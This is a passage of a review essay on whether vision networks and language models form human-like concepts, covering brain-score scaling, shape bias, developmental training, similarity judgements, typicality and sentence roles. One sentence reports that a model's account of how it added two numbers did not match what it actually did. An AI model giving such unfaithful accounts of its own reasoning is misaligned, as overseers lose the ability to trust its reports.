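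In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) repeated the network test with 99 pictures and a wider range of networks. A standard AlexNet again grouped lookalikes with objects. The correlation was 0.60 for that arrangement and 0.07 for the one that grouped lookalikes with animals. Networks with a shape bias, more natural training categories or feedback connections did the same. So did a varied collection of networks that the organizers of a 2024 brain-modelling competition tested independently.

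CLIP was an exception, placing lookalikes about halfway between objects and animals, with correlations of 0.37 for the object grouping and 0.36 for the animal grouping. A captioning system built on CLIP described the cow mug as a coffee cup "with a cow on it", which is arguably better than either grouping. Only explicit training to classify lookalikes with animals produced a clear animal grouping like the cortex's.

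### Unequal conditions

Critics of such comparisons point out that people and networks are often tested under different conditions. People may look at a picture for longer, and their brains can use feedback to reprocess it, whereas many networks process it in a single pass. Geirhos and colleagues tried to reduce this advantage by showing each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noisy pattern that interrupts further processing. People still overwhelmingly chose shape. But 300 milliseconds leaves time for some feedback, so feedback may still have contributed.

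More direct evidence on the lookalikes comes from Chen, Leys and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while showing them similar pictures (*The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, 2023). The first responses to lookalikes already resembled responses to animals, and signs of the lookalikes' true identity were weaker and came later. Together with Duyck and colleagues' result for a network with feedback, this makes it unlikely that a lack of feedback explains the networks' grouping.

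The choice of answers offered can widen or narrow the measured gap between people and networks. In the metamer experiments, having only 16 options helped people, because they could sometimes guess correctly from a badly distorted image. They would probably have done worse if they could name anything, so the limited options don't explain away the gap.

People and machines may differ less on adversarial images when people are given labels to choose from. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people saw such images with a choice of labels and guessed which one a machine had given. They did well above chance for most of the images, so people can detect more in them than their spontaneous answers suggest. But guessing a machine's label is different from seeing the object that way. These experiments also don't affect the main result of Ilyas and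 colleagues, which depends on what networks learned from the altered images, not on how people labelled them.

Experience is harder to equalize, because people grow up with drawings, shadows and toy animals, while most of the networks in these studies were trained mainly on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and outlines, but they were reluctant to conclude that the networks were poor at using shape, because the networks had not been trained on such pictures. They made the conflict images partly to avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues measured low accuracy on the conflict images, which suggests that these were unfamiliar too. This is another reason to treat the size of the original texture bias with caution.

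Duyck and colleagues suspect that experience also explains the lookalikes, because many children meet toy animals before real ones, and adults encourage them to treat the toys as animals. They can't exclude an evolved tendency, which would fit their results equally well. If childhood experience is the cause, a network with the same experience might group the cow mug with the cow. The difference still wouldn't be an artefact of the test, because the networks tested lacked that experience and do represent the mug differently.

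## Whether scale or training conditions bring networks closer to people

If people see a cow-shaped mug as a cow because they grew up with toy animals, researchers might change how a network represents the mug by changing its training data. The convergence hypothesis implies that networks should also match human brains more closely as they become more capable. Huh and colleagues count the match between networks and brains as support for this hypothesis.

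If capability drives convergence, better networks should become more human-like even when nobody trains them to. If data and training goals determine what a network represents, better networks may stop getting closer to people, or even move away, until someone changes those conditions. Both could be partly true. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks may match brains because the two have similar tasks and data, in which case scale might help only while those stay similar.

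Most studies compare networks that developers built for other purposes. The large ones usually also have newer designs and more varied data, so it is hard to tell whether size, design or data affects how closely a network matches people.

### Changing size, training and images separately

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) changed one factor at a time across eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta that learns from unlabelled images. They trained five versions, with 21 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 1.7 billion images from sources such as Instagram and street views. The other three shared a 300-million-parameter design, and each learned from 10 million images of a different kind: ordinary photographs, satellite pictures or microscope images of cells.

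The researchers compared these networks with scans of eight people looking at scenes and magnetic recordings of four people looking at objects. They scored each network by linear predictivity, the correlation between its predictions and the brain's responses to new pictures. For the largest network, the average correlation across the scans rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after, and reached 0.45 at the best-predicted point in the brain.

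Size had a smaller effect. The four smaller networks ended with averages of 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, from smallest to largest, even though the last has about 50 times as many parameters as the first. The largest network averaged 0.09, which is below all four, so the two sets of averages may not cover the same parts of the brain. Extra size helped most in prefrontal regions and least in early visual areas.

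Training on ordinary photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells made the networks more brain-like, but ordinary photographs did so most, even in the early visual area V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary photographs resemble what human brains have learned from. However, the people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary photographs, so the networks trained on satellite or cell images were tested on a kind of picture absent from their training. Ordinary photographs also show a greater variety of things than pictures of cells do, and that variety may matter more than whether the images come from human surroundings.

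The similarities appeared in a consistent order. Raugel and colleagues measured how much training it took for each score to reach half its final value. The score for matching order in time, with early layers predicting the brain's early responses and late layers its later ones, took 0.7 per cent of training. The overall score took about 2 per cent, and the score for matching order in space, with later layers predicting regions farther from V1, took 4 per cent.

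Early visual areas also reached their halfway point sooner than prefrontal regions. The regions that the network matched last were generally those that grow most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88). All the brain recordings came from adults, so this correlation does not show that the network develops as a child does. Many properties of the cortex also change together from back to front, so a correlation with one of them does not show which, if any, explains the order.

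### Do better networks match people better?

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for a link between ability and brain similarity. It compared 630 networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Vision networks were given the photographs, and language models were given captions of them. Networks that did better on standard tests had higher CKA scores with the brain. Test performance accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in these scores among the 36 language models (a correlation of 0.89) and 28 per cent among the 594 vision networks (a correlation of 0.53).

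Some of this could come from size alone, since wider layers can raise CKA by chance and larger language models usually do better on tests. The language result also comes from comparing captions with brain responses to pictures, so it doesn't show that the models process language as people do.

Shen and colleagues found that, during training, networks became more similar to the brain before their test performance improved. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards ability. But the same order could appear if networks learn edges or common words before they can do well on the tests. To show that the step is necessary, researchers would have to prevent brain-like representations from forming and see whether performance suffers.

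López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) and concluded that they support convergence. In one of these studies, Antonello and colleagues found that each doubling of a language model's size improved its predictions of brain activity by about the same amount. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, achieved nearly the maximum match to brain activity, about the same as with billions of words. This suggests that most of the resemblance appears long before a model reaches its full abilities.

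The review's evidence on training conditions is also mixed. Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved their match with the brain by an average of 6 per cent, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit among models of equal size.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that vision networks used to match the brain better as they became more accurate, but now match it less well. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict recordings from monkeys, the match with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Those networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

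Linsley and colleagues found the same pattern in hundreds of other networks, 111 of which recognized objects as accurately as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, differences in size, design or variety of training data did not explain which ones matched the neurons best.

These networks still differed from one another in many ways. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained more than 600 of their own under controlled conditions. They measured how well each network predicted monkey neurons and whether it confused the same objects as primates did. The curves they fitted are

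behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations, and 1 is the best possible score. Raising C from a million to 100 million lifts the behaviour score from 0.39 to 0.54 but the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45. The neural score can never pass 0.48, however large C becomes. The behaviour score has no such limit, but halving its distance from 1 takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

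Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline. The decline may therefore come from how developers train the most accurate networks rather than from accuracy itself. In either case, scale has stopped improving the match with these neurons.

Results from the controlled networks also partly support each side. Convolutional networks matched people better than transformers did at first, but the difference faded as both received more data, as one would expect if capable systems converge. The kind of data also mattered. Networks trained only on photographs of places fell below the general trend, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match.

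### Which human measurement?

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many vision networks with people on similarity judgements, using an odd-one-out task with pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. People disagree with one another on this task, so even the best possible model could match only about 67 per cent of their choices. A network's agreement with people had almost no relation to its accuracy on ImageNet (a correlation of 0.099) or to its number of parameters.

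The training goal made a clear difference, even among networks with the same design. Networks trained on captioned images or on very large, varied collections also did better once the researchers fitted a linear map to the human judgements. The captioned-image networks then reached about 60 to 61.5 per cent, whether they were trained on 400 million images or 6.6 billion. But networks trained on EcoSet, a collection meant to reflect the objects that matter to people, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet did.

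Higher accuracy may do little to bring these judgements closer to people's, because labelling doesn't depend on them. A network can distinguish lizards from ferns perfectly while representing lizards as more similar to ferns than to dogs. Becoming more accurate doesn't require it to change that representation.

Agreement in behaviour, by contrast, partly rises with accuracy automatically. Suppose a person names 95 per cent of pictures correctly and a network names 60 per cent correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right or both be wrong on

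0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59

or 59 per cent of the pictures. If the network improves to 90 per cent, the figure rises to 86 per cent, although its mistakes are still unrelated to the person's. Researchers therefore also compare the pattern of errors, and Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern has become more human-like too.

Researchers used a game called ClickMe to have people highlight the parts of a picture that would help someone recognize an object. They then compared these with the parts that most affected a network's answer. Beyond a certain accuracy, more accurate networks matched people less well, often because they used backgrounds or even watermarks.

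*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) used 86 network representations to predict people's choices as they learned new tasks. Larger networks generally predicted those choices better. But the networks' ranking on this measure had a strong negative relationship with their ranking on ClickMe, so networks that looked more human-like on one measure tended to look less human-like on the other.

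| What researchers compare | Effect of larger or more accurate networks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects primates confuse | match keeps improving, slowly | Gokce and Schrimpf |
| Choices in learning tasks | larger networks match better | *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* |
| Odd-one-out judgements | almost none | Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues |
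| Monkey neurons | match levels off | Gokce and Schrimpf |
| Monkey neurons | match improves, then declines | Linsley and colleagues |
| Useful parts of a picture | match improves, then declines | Linsley and colleagues |

Even a single kind of measurement can fail to settle whether scale or training conditions bring networks closer to people. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. Several very different networks tied for the best match, and on linear predictivity, some predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

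The researchers then looked at relations between visual regions. If a layer corresponds to V1, it should match each of the other regions about as well as another person's V1 does. These patterns of similarity were highly stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. A rising brain score may therefore be weak evidence that a network is organized more like a brain.

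### Growing up with blurry vision

Newborn babies see a blurry, low-contrast and nearly colourless world, while networks usually get sharp pictures from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether this difference matters. They combined decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule. In the main version, each pass through the training images stood for two months of life. For colour, for example, the network saw

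picture = (1 − S) × grey version + S × colour version

with S rising from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult. The schedule also reduced blur with age and gradually let in fainter contrasts. All the tests used sharp pictures.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 1.5 million photographs and gave them the test in which an object's shape conflicts with its texture.

| Training | Shape share | Accuracy on photographs |
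|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures throughout | 34% | 63.0% |
| Schedule chosen for accuracy | 70% | 65.0% |
| Balanced schedule | 83% | 58.7% |

A schedule chosen to favour shape reached 90 per cent, not far below adults. The first two rows matter most for the dispute over capability. The two networks had the same design, learned from the same photographs and were about equally accurate, but one relied on shape twice as much as the other.

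The order of the pictures contributed to the effect, as the network chose shape less often when the researchers shuffled the stages of development. Contrast mattered more than blur, which earlier studies had concentrated on. In a smaller experiment, the full schedule gave a shape share of 85 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for contrast alone and 41 per cent for blur alone. Lu and colleagues explain that strong contrasts tend to carry an object's overall form, while weak ones carry much of its texture, so a network that can't detect weak contrasts at first has to start with form.

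The shape-texture test has known faults, so results on other tests are important. Lu and colleagues used scenes in which the layout forms a hidden shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 9 per cent of them, and the network with the strongest schedule did so in 36 per cent. A network trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings managed only 14 per cent, despite its high shape score on the older test. The schedule also made networks better at recognizing noisy pictures and less prone to errors on adversarial ones. But 36 per cent is low for a task that Lu and colleagues describe as effortless for people, and the balanced schedule reduced accuracy somewhat.

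The researchers also chose the schedule's strength by trying many settings and comparing the resulting shape scores and accuracy. The same settings then worked on other collections of photographs and raised the shape share in eight other network designs, so the effect is not limited to one network. But the tuning weakens the claim that a baby's actual visual experience would have this effect, and Lu and colleagues say their schedule is not a faithful copy of infant vision.

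Some evidence comes from children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognizing how the parts of an object fit together, even after surgery. Lu and colleagues think this may be because the children missed the gradual development of sight. But the children also missed a period of ordinary visual experience, which could cause the trouble by itself.

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes networks that learned from unlabelled videos under similar limits on colour and sharpness and also became better at handling damaged pictures. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) changed the design instead of the data. It reports that a network with early layers modelled on the visual area V2 made choices and errors more like people's than other networks of the same design did.

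### Teaching networks what people find similar

Researchers can also train networks directly on human judgements. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear map to an existing vision network to make its similarities match people's odd-one-out choices. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7 per cent of test trios, close to the noise ceiling. They then had the teacher judge many new trios and trained other networks to reproduce its similarities.

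The researchers tested the trained networks against judgements from 473 people. The networks improved most on trios from broadly different categories. Before training, they agreed with the majority of participants on 36 to 57 per cent of these trios, so the worst was barely better than guessing. After training, they agreed on 66 to 69 per cent. Individual participants agreed with the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time, so the trained networks predicted the majority answer better than one person's answer did. The networks also became less certain on the trios that people took longer to judge.

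The networks improved less on finer distinctions, such as those between similar animals. The retrained networks scored 59 to 63 per cent, below the human figure of 66, and the best of them did no better than one of the original networks. Scale alone didn't close the gap either. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large Google models that handle images and text, did about as well as the better original vision networks or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones.

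The training changed which things the networks placed close together. One network had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background, but after the training it placed them near other animals. When networks had to learn a category from a single example, the training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons.

Networks trained to imitate human judgements unsurprisingly got better at imitating them. The more informative result is that a linear map was enough to make a good teacher, so the original network must already have held most of the information behind people's choices. It was already fairly human-like by a standard that ignores linear maps, though not by one that compares distances.

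Linsley and colleagues used a method they call Harmonization to train networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had highlighted in ClickMe. The networks also became better at predicting the activity of neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex. This is stronger evidence because the training included no neural recordings.

### From changing a network to explaining a mind

These experiments are good evidence that training conditions can change what networks represent. Lu and colleagues changed the training schedule but kept the photographs and network design the same, so neither can explain the higher shape scores. Raugel and colleagues likewise showed that network size has an effect of its own. It is hard to say whether size or training conditions matter more in general, because a shape score and a correlation with brain activity are on different scales.

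Finding a way to make a network more human-like doesn't explain why people are the way they are. Geirhos and colleagues also got a network to favour shape by training it on repainted photographs, but children don't learn from repainted photographs. Several different training conditions can evidently produce a preference for shape. The developmental schedule is a more plausible explanation for people because babies do begin with poor vision, but they also handle objects, move around and learn words, which could also contribute.

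None of the experiments reproduces evolution. The training schedule imitates one result of human biology, the slow development of sight, but the networks did not inherit wiring from ancestors that had to find food and avoid predators. The human judgements come from adults whose brains evolution had already shaped, so a network trained on them can pick up some of evolution's effects without evolving. If networks still differ from people after such training, researchers can't yet tell whether closing the gap would take an evolutionary history or just training that is more like a human childhood.

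## Whether learning from human text yields human concepts

Muttenthaler and colleagues had to collect human judgements to teach vision networks which things people find similar. A language model can pick up much of the same information from its ordinary training data. Writers call poodles and mastiffs dogs, but not foxes, and they mention that dogs bark, need walks and have owners.

Language models are the hardest case for the view that machine concepts must be alien, because their training data already contain human categories. Carlsmith therefore expects them to learn many human-like representations early in training. *Language writ large* suggests that language at a large enough scale also has built-in constraints, which could help explain why a model writes coherently about things it has never seen or touched. If even language models organize the world differently from people, there is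 little reason to expect a closer match from networks trained without human text. But a match between language models and people would reveal little about those other networks.

Text may be only a partial record of the concepts behind it. People write for readers who already know how a rose smells or how it feels to lift a suitcase, so they seldom describe either in detail. Language can make up for some missing experience. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with limited vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. But those people could also touch, hear and move around, which a text-only model can't do.

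Saying that a model has human concepts could mean that it answers questions as people do, that researchers can find the distinctions people draw encoded in its internal activity, or that it uses those distinctions as people do when it draws conclusions and acts. For example, people who hear that robins carry a disease tend to suspect other birds more readily than people who hear the same about penguins. A model could answer that robins are more typical birds than penguins, and even encode that fact, without using it to draw such conclusions. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 matched what people say but not what the model did.

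### Sixty-six dimensions of similarity

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues tested whether models answer as people do. They collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from language models, covering 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which takes only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. The human judgements came from the public THINGS collection, which contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

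The third object affects the choice. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an early study using this task, a tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. The 4.7 million judgements cover less than half a per cent of the possible trios, so the researchers fitted a model to predict the rest.

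The fitted model gives each object a list of numbers, none of them below zero, with one number for each dimension. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For objects i, j and k, the chance of choosing k as the odd one out is

P(k) = e^s(i, j) / (e^s(i, j) + e^s(i, k) + e^s(j, k))

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "mammal" and "small". The mouse has (2, 1), the horse (2, 0) and the minnow (0, 1). The similarity is 4 for mouse and horse, 1 for mouse and minnow, and 0 for horse and minnow. The formula predicts that the minnow is the odd one out 94 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded answers, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero. Each object then scores on only a few dimensions, which makes the dimensions easier to name.

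Du and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions for each model, including one for animals and one for fine-grained patterns. These matched the dimensions from human answers well, and they also matched activity in parts of the brain that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' object representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical.

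This is good evidence about the models' answers, but Du and colleagues inferred the dimensions from those answers rather than from the models' internals. The method would produce the same dimensions for any two systems that answered every trio alike, however differently they worked inside. The match with the brain doesn't remove this problem. People's similarity judgements already partly match brain activity, so a model that reproduces those judgements will also match it to some extent.

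*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) comes closer to testing what a model encodes, because it used representations from inside LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta. These predicted many of people's odd-one-out choices, but their accuracy stayed below the noise ceiling of about 68 per cent, and they seemed to diverge from human judgements on visual dimensions. Part of that gap may arise because people judged photographs, which show a particular tomato or table, while the model had only words.

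### Human categories, but not their typical members

People consider some members of a category more typical than others; to most, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models encode both the categories and these differences in typicality. They used ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. They tested more than 40 open models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model.

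The researchers recovered each model's categories with k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups so that each item lies close to the centre of its group. They compared these groups with human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model scored significantly above chance. The average was about 0.45 for the input embeddings, which are the same for a word in every sentence, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer.

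BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, simple methods that learn from which words occur near each other, came close to modern language models. This supports the idea that human categories are already present in text, since even simple methods can find them. In OLMo-7B, whose developers saved copies of the model throughout training, agreement with human categories reached 80 per cent of its final level in about the first tenth of training.

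The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with human typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most decoder models, the text-generating kind that today's chatbots are based on. It was even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best.

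This test detects typicality only if the model encodes it as closeness to the category's name, so the result is evidence against only that simple form of human-like encoding. Shani and colleagues did not test whether the model encodes typicality in some other way, or whether it gives human-like answers when asked which bird is more typical.

They also conclude that models compress information more aggressively than people do. Their score for a set of groups, where lower means more efficient, is

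score = complexity + distortion

Complexity is the number of bits you learn about which item it is when someone tells you its group. With n items in groups of size c, it is

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ c log₂ c

Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. K-means groups scored lower than human categories for every model. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept less efficient categories because they need them for flexible reasoning.

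But the result may partly follow from the method. For example, Systems A and B each divide a mouse, a horse, a minnow and a tuna into two pairs. Any such division has a complexity of 1 bit, so the two systems differ only in distortion.

| Grouping | Score on A's map | Score on B's map |
|---|---|---|
| mammals and fish | 1.25 | 5 |
| small and large animals | 5 | 1.25 |

A system's grouping looks efficient when measured by that system's own similarities and inefficient when measured by the other's. Shani and colleagues measure distortion in embedding space, where k-means is designed to form groups with low distortion. Human categories would therefore probably score worse even if they were just as efficient when measured by human similarities. This makes the claim about compression weaker than the findings on categories and typicality. The scores also had no clear relation to the models' results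 on MMLU, a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.20).

### What text leaves out about a flower

Xu and colleagues asked models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 properties and compared the ratings with those of thousands of people. Six properties concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences "flower" by smelling. Five concerned movements of body parts, such as the hand or the torso. The other seven, such as emotional arousal and size, concerned neither directly. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images.

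People disagree about such ratings too, so the researchers compared how much a model agreed with individual people to how much people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of property | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| neither senses nor movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
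| movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Models matched human ratings of the same kinds of word closely on some properties and poorly on others. This pattern barely changed when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were, so concreteness alone does not explain the gap. For example, a model can match people on how pleasant a flower is but not on how much they experience it by smell. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do worst on movement because people write about it less, or because understanding it depends more on having a body.

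GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in properties closely related to vision. How closely a property related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. This fits the idea that images supply something text lacks. However, the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and their developers have published little about how they trained them.

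*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that anyone who thinks sensory experience matters for concepts should be able to identify a measurable difference between systems with and without it. Xu and colleagues found such a difference, but it was in the systems' answers. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' ratings by training them on some of the human ratings. The models may therefore have already contained some of the missing information, in a form that ordinary questions did not bring out.

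Even a better rating wouldn't show that a model had learned what smelling is like. The instructions for emotional arousal asked how arousing "human beings" think each word is, and a model can answer that by predicting what people would say. People learn concepts from language and experience at once, and Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see the main value of the study in using models to estimate how much language contributes alone.

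### Who brought whom

People learn who did what to whom from sentences, which single words can't convey. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, tested whether language models and brains combine words and roles in the same way. They wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. One set started from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some of the others in that set swapped the roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment. Others added details or replaced a word.

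Thirty people read the sentences in a high-resolution brain scanner, and 502 others rated the similarity of pairs of sentences online. The researchers used RSA to compare both kinds of data with several computer models, controlling for sentence length. One baseline averaged the embeddings of a sentence's words and ignored their order. The transformer score was the average for five models: ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and an embedding model from OpenAI. A structure-aware model called VerbNet-CN labelled each part of a sentence by its role, such as who acts and what they act on, and compared the sentences role by role.

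The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs, but only 918 come from the same set and share most of their words. The brain correlations below are for areas that process language.

| Model | Brain, 918 pairs | Ratings, 918 pairs | Ratings, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 | 0.510 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 | 0.568 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.070 | 0.698 | about 0.09 below transformers |
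| GPT-4, asked for ratings | not tested | 0.838 | 0.616 |

VerbNet-CN matched both the brain and people's ratings better than the transformers did on the 918 pairs, but the transformers matched the ratings better across all 5,778. The ratings result reversed because 84 per cent of all pairs join sentences from different sets, which differ in their words. Suppose people rate a swapped pair 0.4, a pair with an added detail 0.8 and a pair from different sets 0.1, while a model rates them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The model correctly ranks the unrelated pair last but puts the other two in the wrong order. That mistake greatly weakens its match with people's ratings on the 918 pairs. It matters less across all 5,778, because most comparisons there involve unrelated sentences, which can be ranked by their words alone.

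VerbNet-CN counts any role that two sentences both contain as a similarity, so unrelated sentences can look more alike just because each mentions a time and a place. This probably contributed to its lower score on the full set. The reversal appeared only in the ratings. On the brain data for all pairs, transformers and VerbNet-CN differed by just 0.009.

A correlation can be negative for the same reason. Swapped sentences share nearly all their words, but they produced less similar brain activity than sentences with added details, which share fewer words. A model that relies on shared words therefore ranks the pairs by similarity in roughly the reverse of the brain's order.

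### How much the brain result shows

Both −0.045 and 0.070 are small, though the difference between them was highly significant. A more serious problem is that people's ratings barely correlated with the brain data on the 918 pairs. By this measure, VerbNet-CN resembled the brain more than people's ratings did. Fodor and colleagues point out that the raters compared sentences side by side, while a different group read them one at a time in the scanner. As with the cow-shaped mug, two measurements of people disagreed, so a model can't fully match both.

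A transformer can identify who did what, even if transformer embeddings don't give roles as much weight as the brain seems to. GPT-4, used as a chatbot, matched human ratings of the 918 pairs better than any other method, and VerbNet-CN also relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. None of the five transformers is a chatbot. The headline of a November 2026 news report on the study, *Мозг различает смысл предложений лучше языковых моделей* ("The brain distinguishes the meaning of sentences better than language models"), is therefore too broad.

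Reviewers of *When word order matters* made the related objection that transformers might encode sentence structure along with much else that the comparison picks up. As with CKA, a model could encode roles reliably in a small part of its activity and still get a low score. Fodor and colleagues agree that their results don't show a failure to encode roles. They claim that transformers don't combine roles and word meanings into a representation organized like the brain's.

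Studies using natural speech often find a closer match between language models and brains. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) describes one in which people listened to a 30-minute podcast, and deeper layers of the models matched later brain responses. But words and their roles in a sentence vary together in ordinary speech, so a close match could come mostly from the words. Fodor and colleagues cite experiments in which shuffling the words in sentences only modestly reduced how well models predicted brain activity.

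### Using the distinction

To find out whether a model uses the roles words play in a sentence, researchers have to change how the model represents those roles and see whether its behaviour changes. The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста* (October 2026) describes such an experiment by researchers at Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft. They proposed that a model stores each word together with its role, and they fitted a formula that builds representations this way. They then replaced a model's own representation of a text with the formula's. If the proposal was wrong, the model should have stopped working properly.

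It held up in several small networks and seven large language models, including versions of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3. The researchers examined GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, most closely. With the replaced representations, it did almost as well as usual on logic, grammar, program code and arithmetic, where the largest difference was 2.36 per cent. They also edited single roles. For example, when they moved "smart" from the poet to the spy in "The spy helped the smart poet", the model behaved as if its input had been "The smart spy helped the poet". Such edits worked about 90 per cent of the time on average.

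This is stronger evidence that models encode and use roles than a similarity score would be. It is compatible with the brain study, because a model can rely on roles to answer a question even if those roles have little effect on the overall similarity of its sentence representations. But the experiment did not compare the models with people, and the researchers caution that only separate work on brain data could show whether brains use a similar scheme.

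People also use one concept in many tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested this in people and language models, using 30 items. It compared the structure implied by lists of each item's features with the structure implied by similarity judgements. The two agreed for people, but for the language models of the time, the structure depended on the task. A model could therefore do reasonably well on each task without having a single stable concept behind both. Current models are far more capable, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison to know whether the result still holds.

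## How to compare a machine concept with a human one

Researchers who look inside language models often name the features they find. If a pattern of activity appears mostly when a model reads or writes lies, they may call it the "deception" feature. The name implies that the feature covers the same cases as the human concept, and that the model uses it to draw the conclusions a person would draw about someone deceptive. A name that fits a good sample of cases will probably fit the rest if capable systems converge on the same concepts. Otherwise, it may fit only cases like those in the sample.

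### A label that is right 98 per cent of the time

Suppose researchers test a deception feature on 10,000 messages that people have already judged.

| Kind of message | Messages | Feature agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,000 | 8,990 |
| Plain lie | 800 | 790 |
| True but meant to mislead | 200 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,800 |

The feature matches people's judgments on 98 per cent of the messages, which seems to support the label, but it misses nine in ten of the messages that use true statements to mislead. For example, a seller might say that a car passed its last inspection without adding that it has crashed since. Such messages account for 180 of the 200 disagreements.

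The average looks good only because such messages are rare. If they make up a share r of all messages, then

error rate = 0.002 × (1 − r) + 0.9 × r

This gives an error rate of 2 per cent for the test set, where r is 0.02, but 9 per cent if r is 0.1 and 45 per cent if r is 0.5. If the 200 errors had been spread evenly across all kinds of message, the error rate would stay at 2 per cent whatever the mix of messages.

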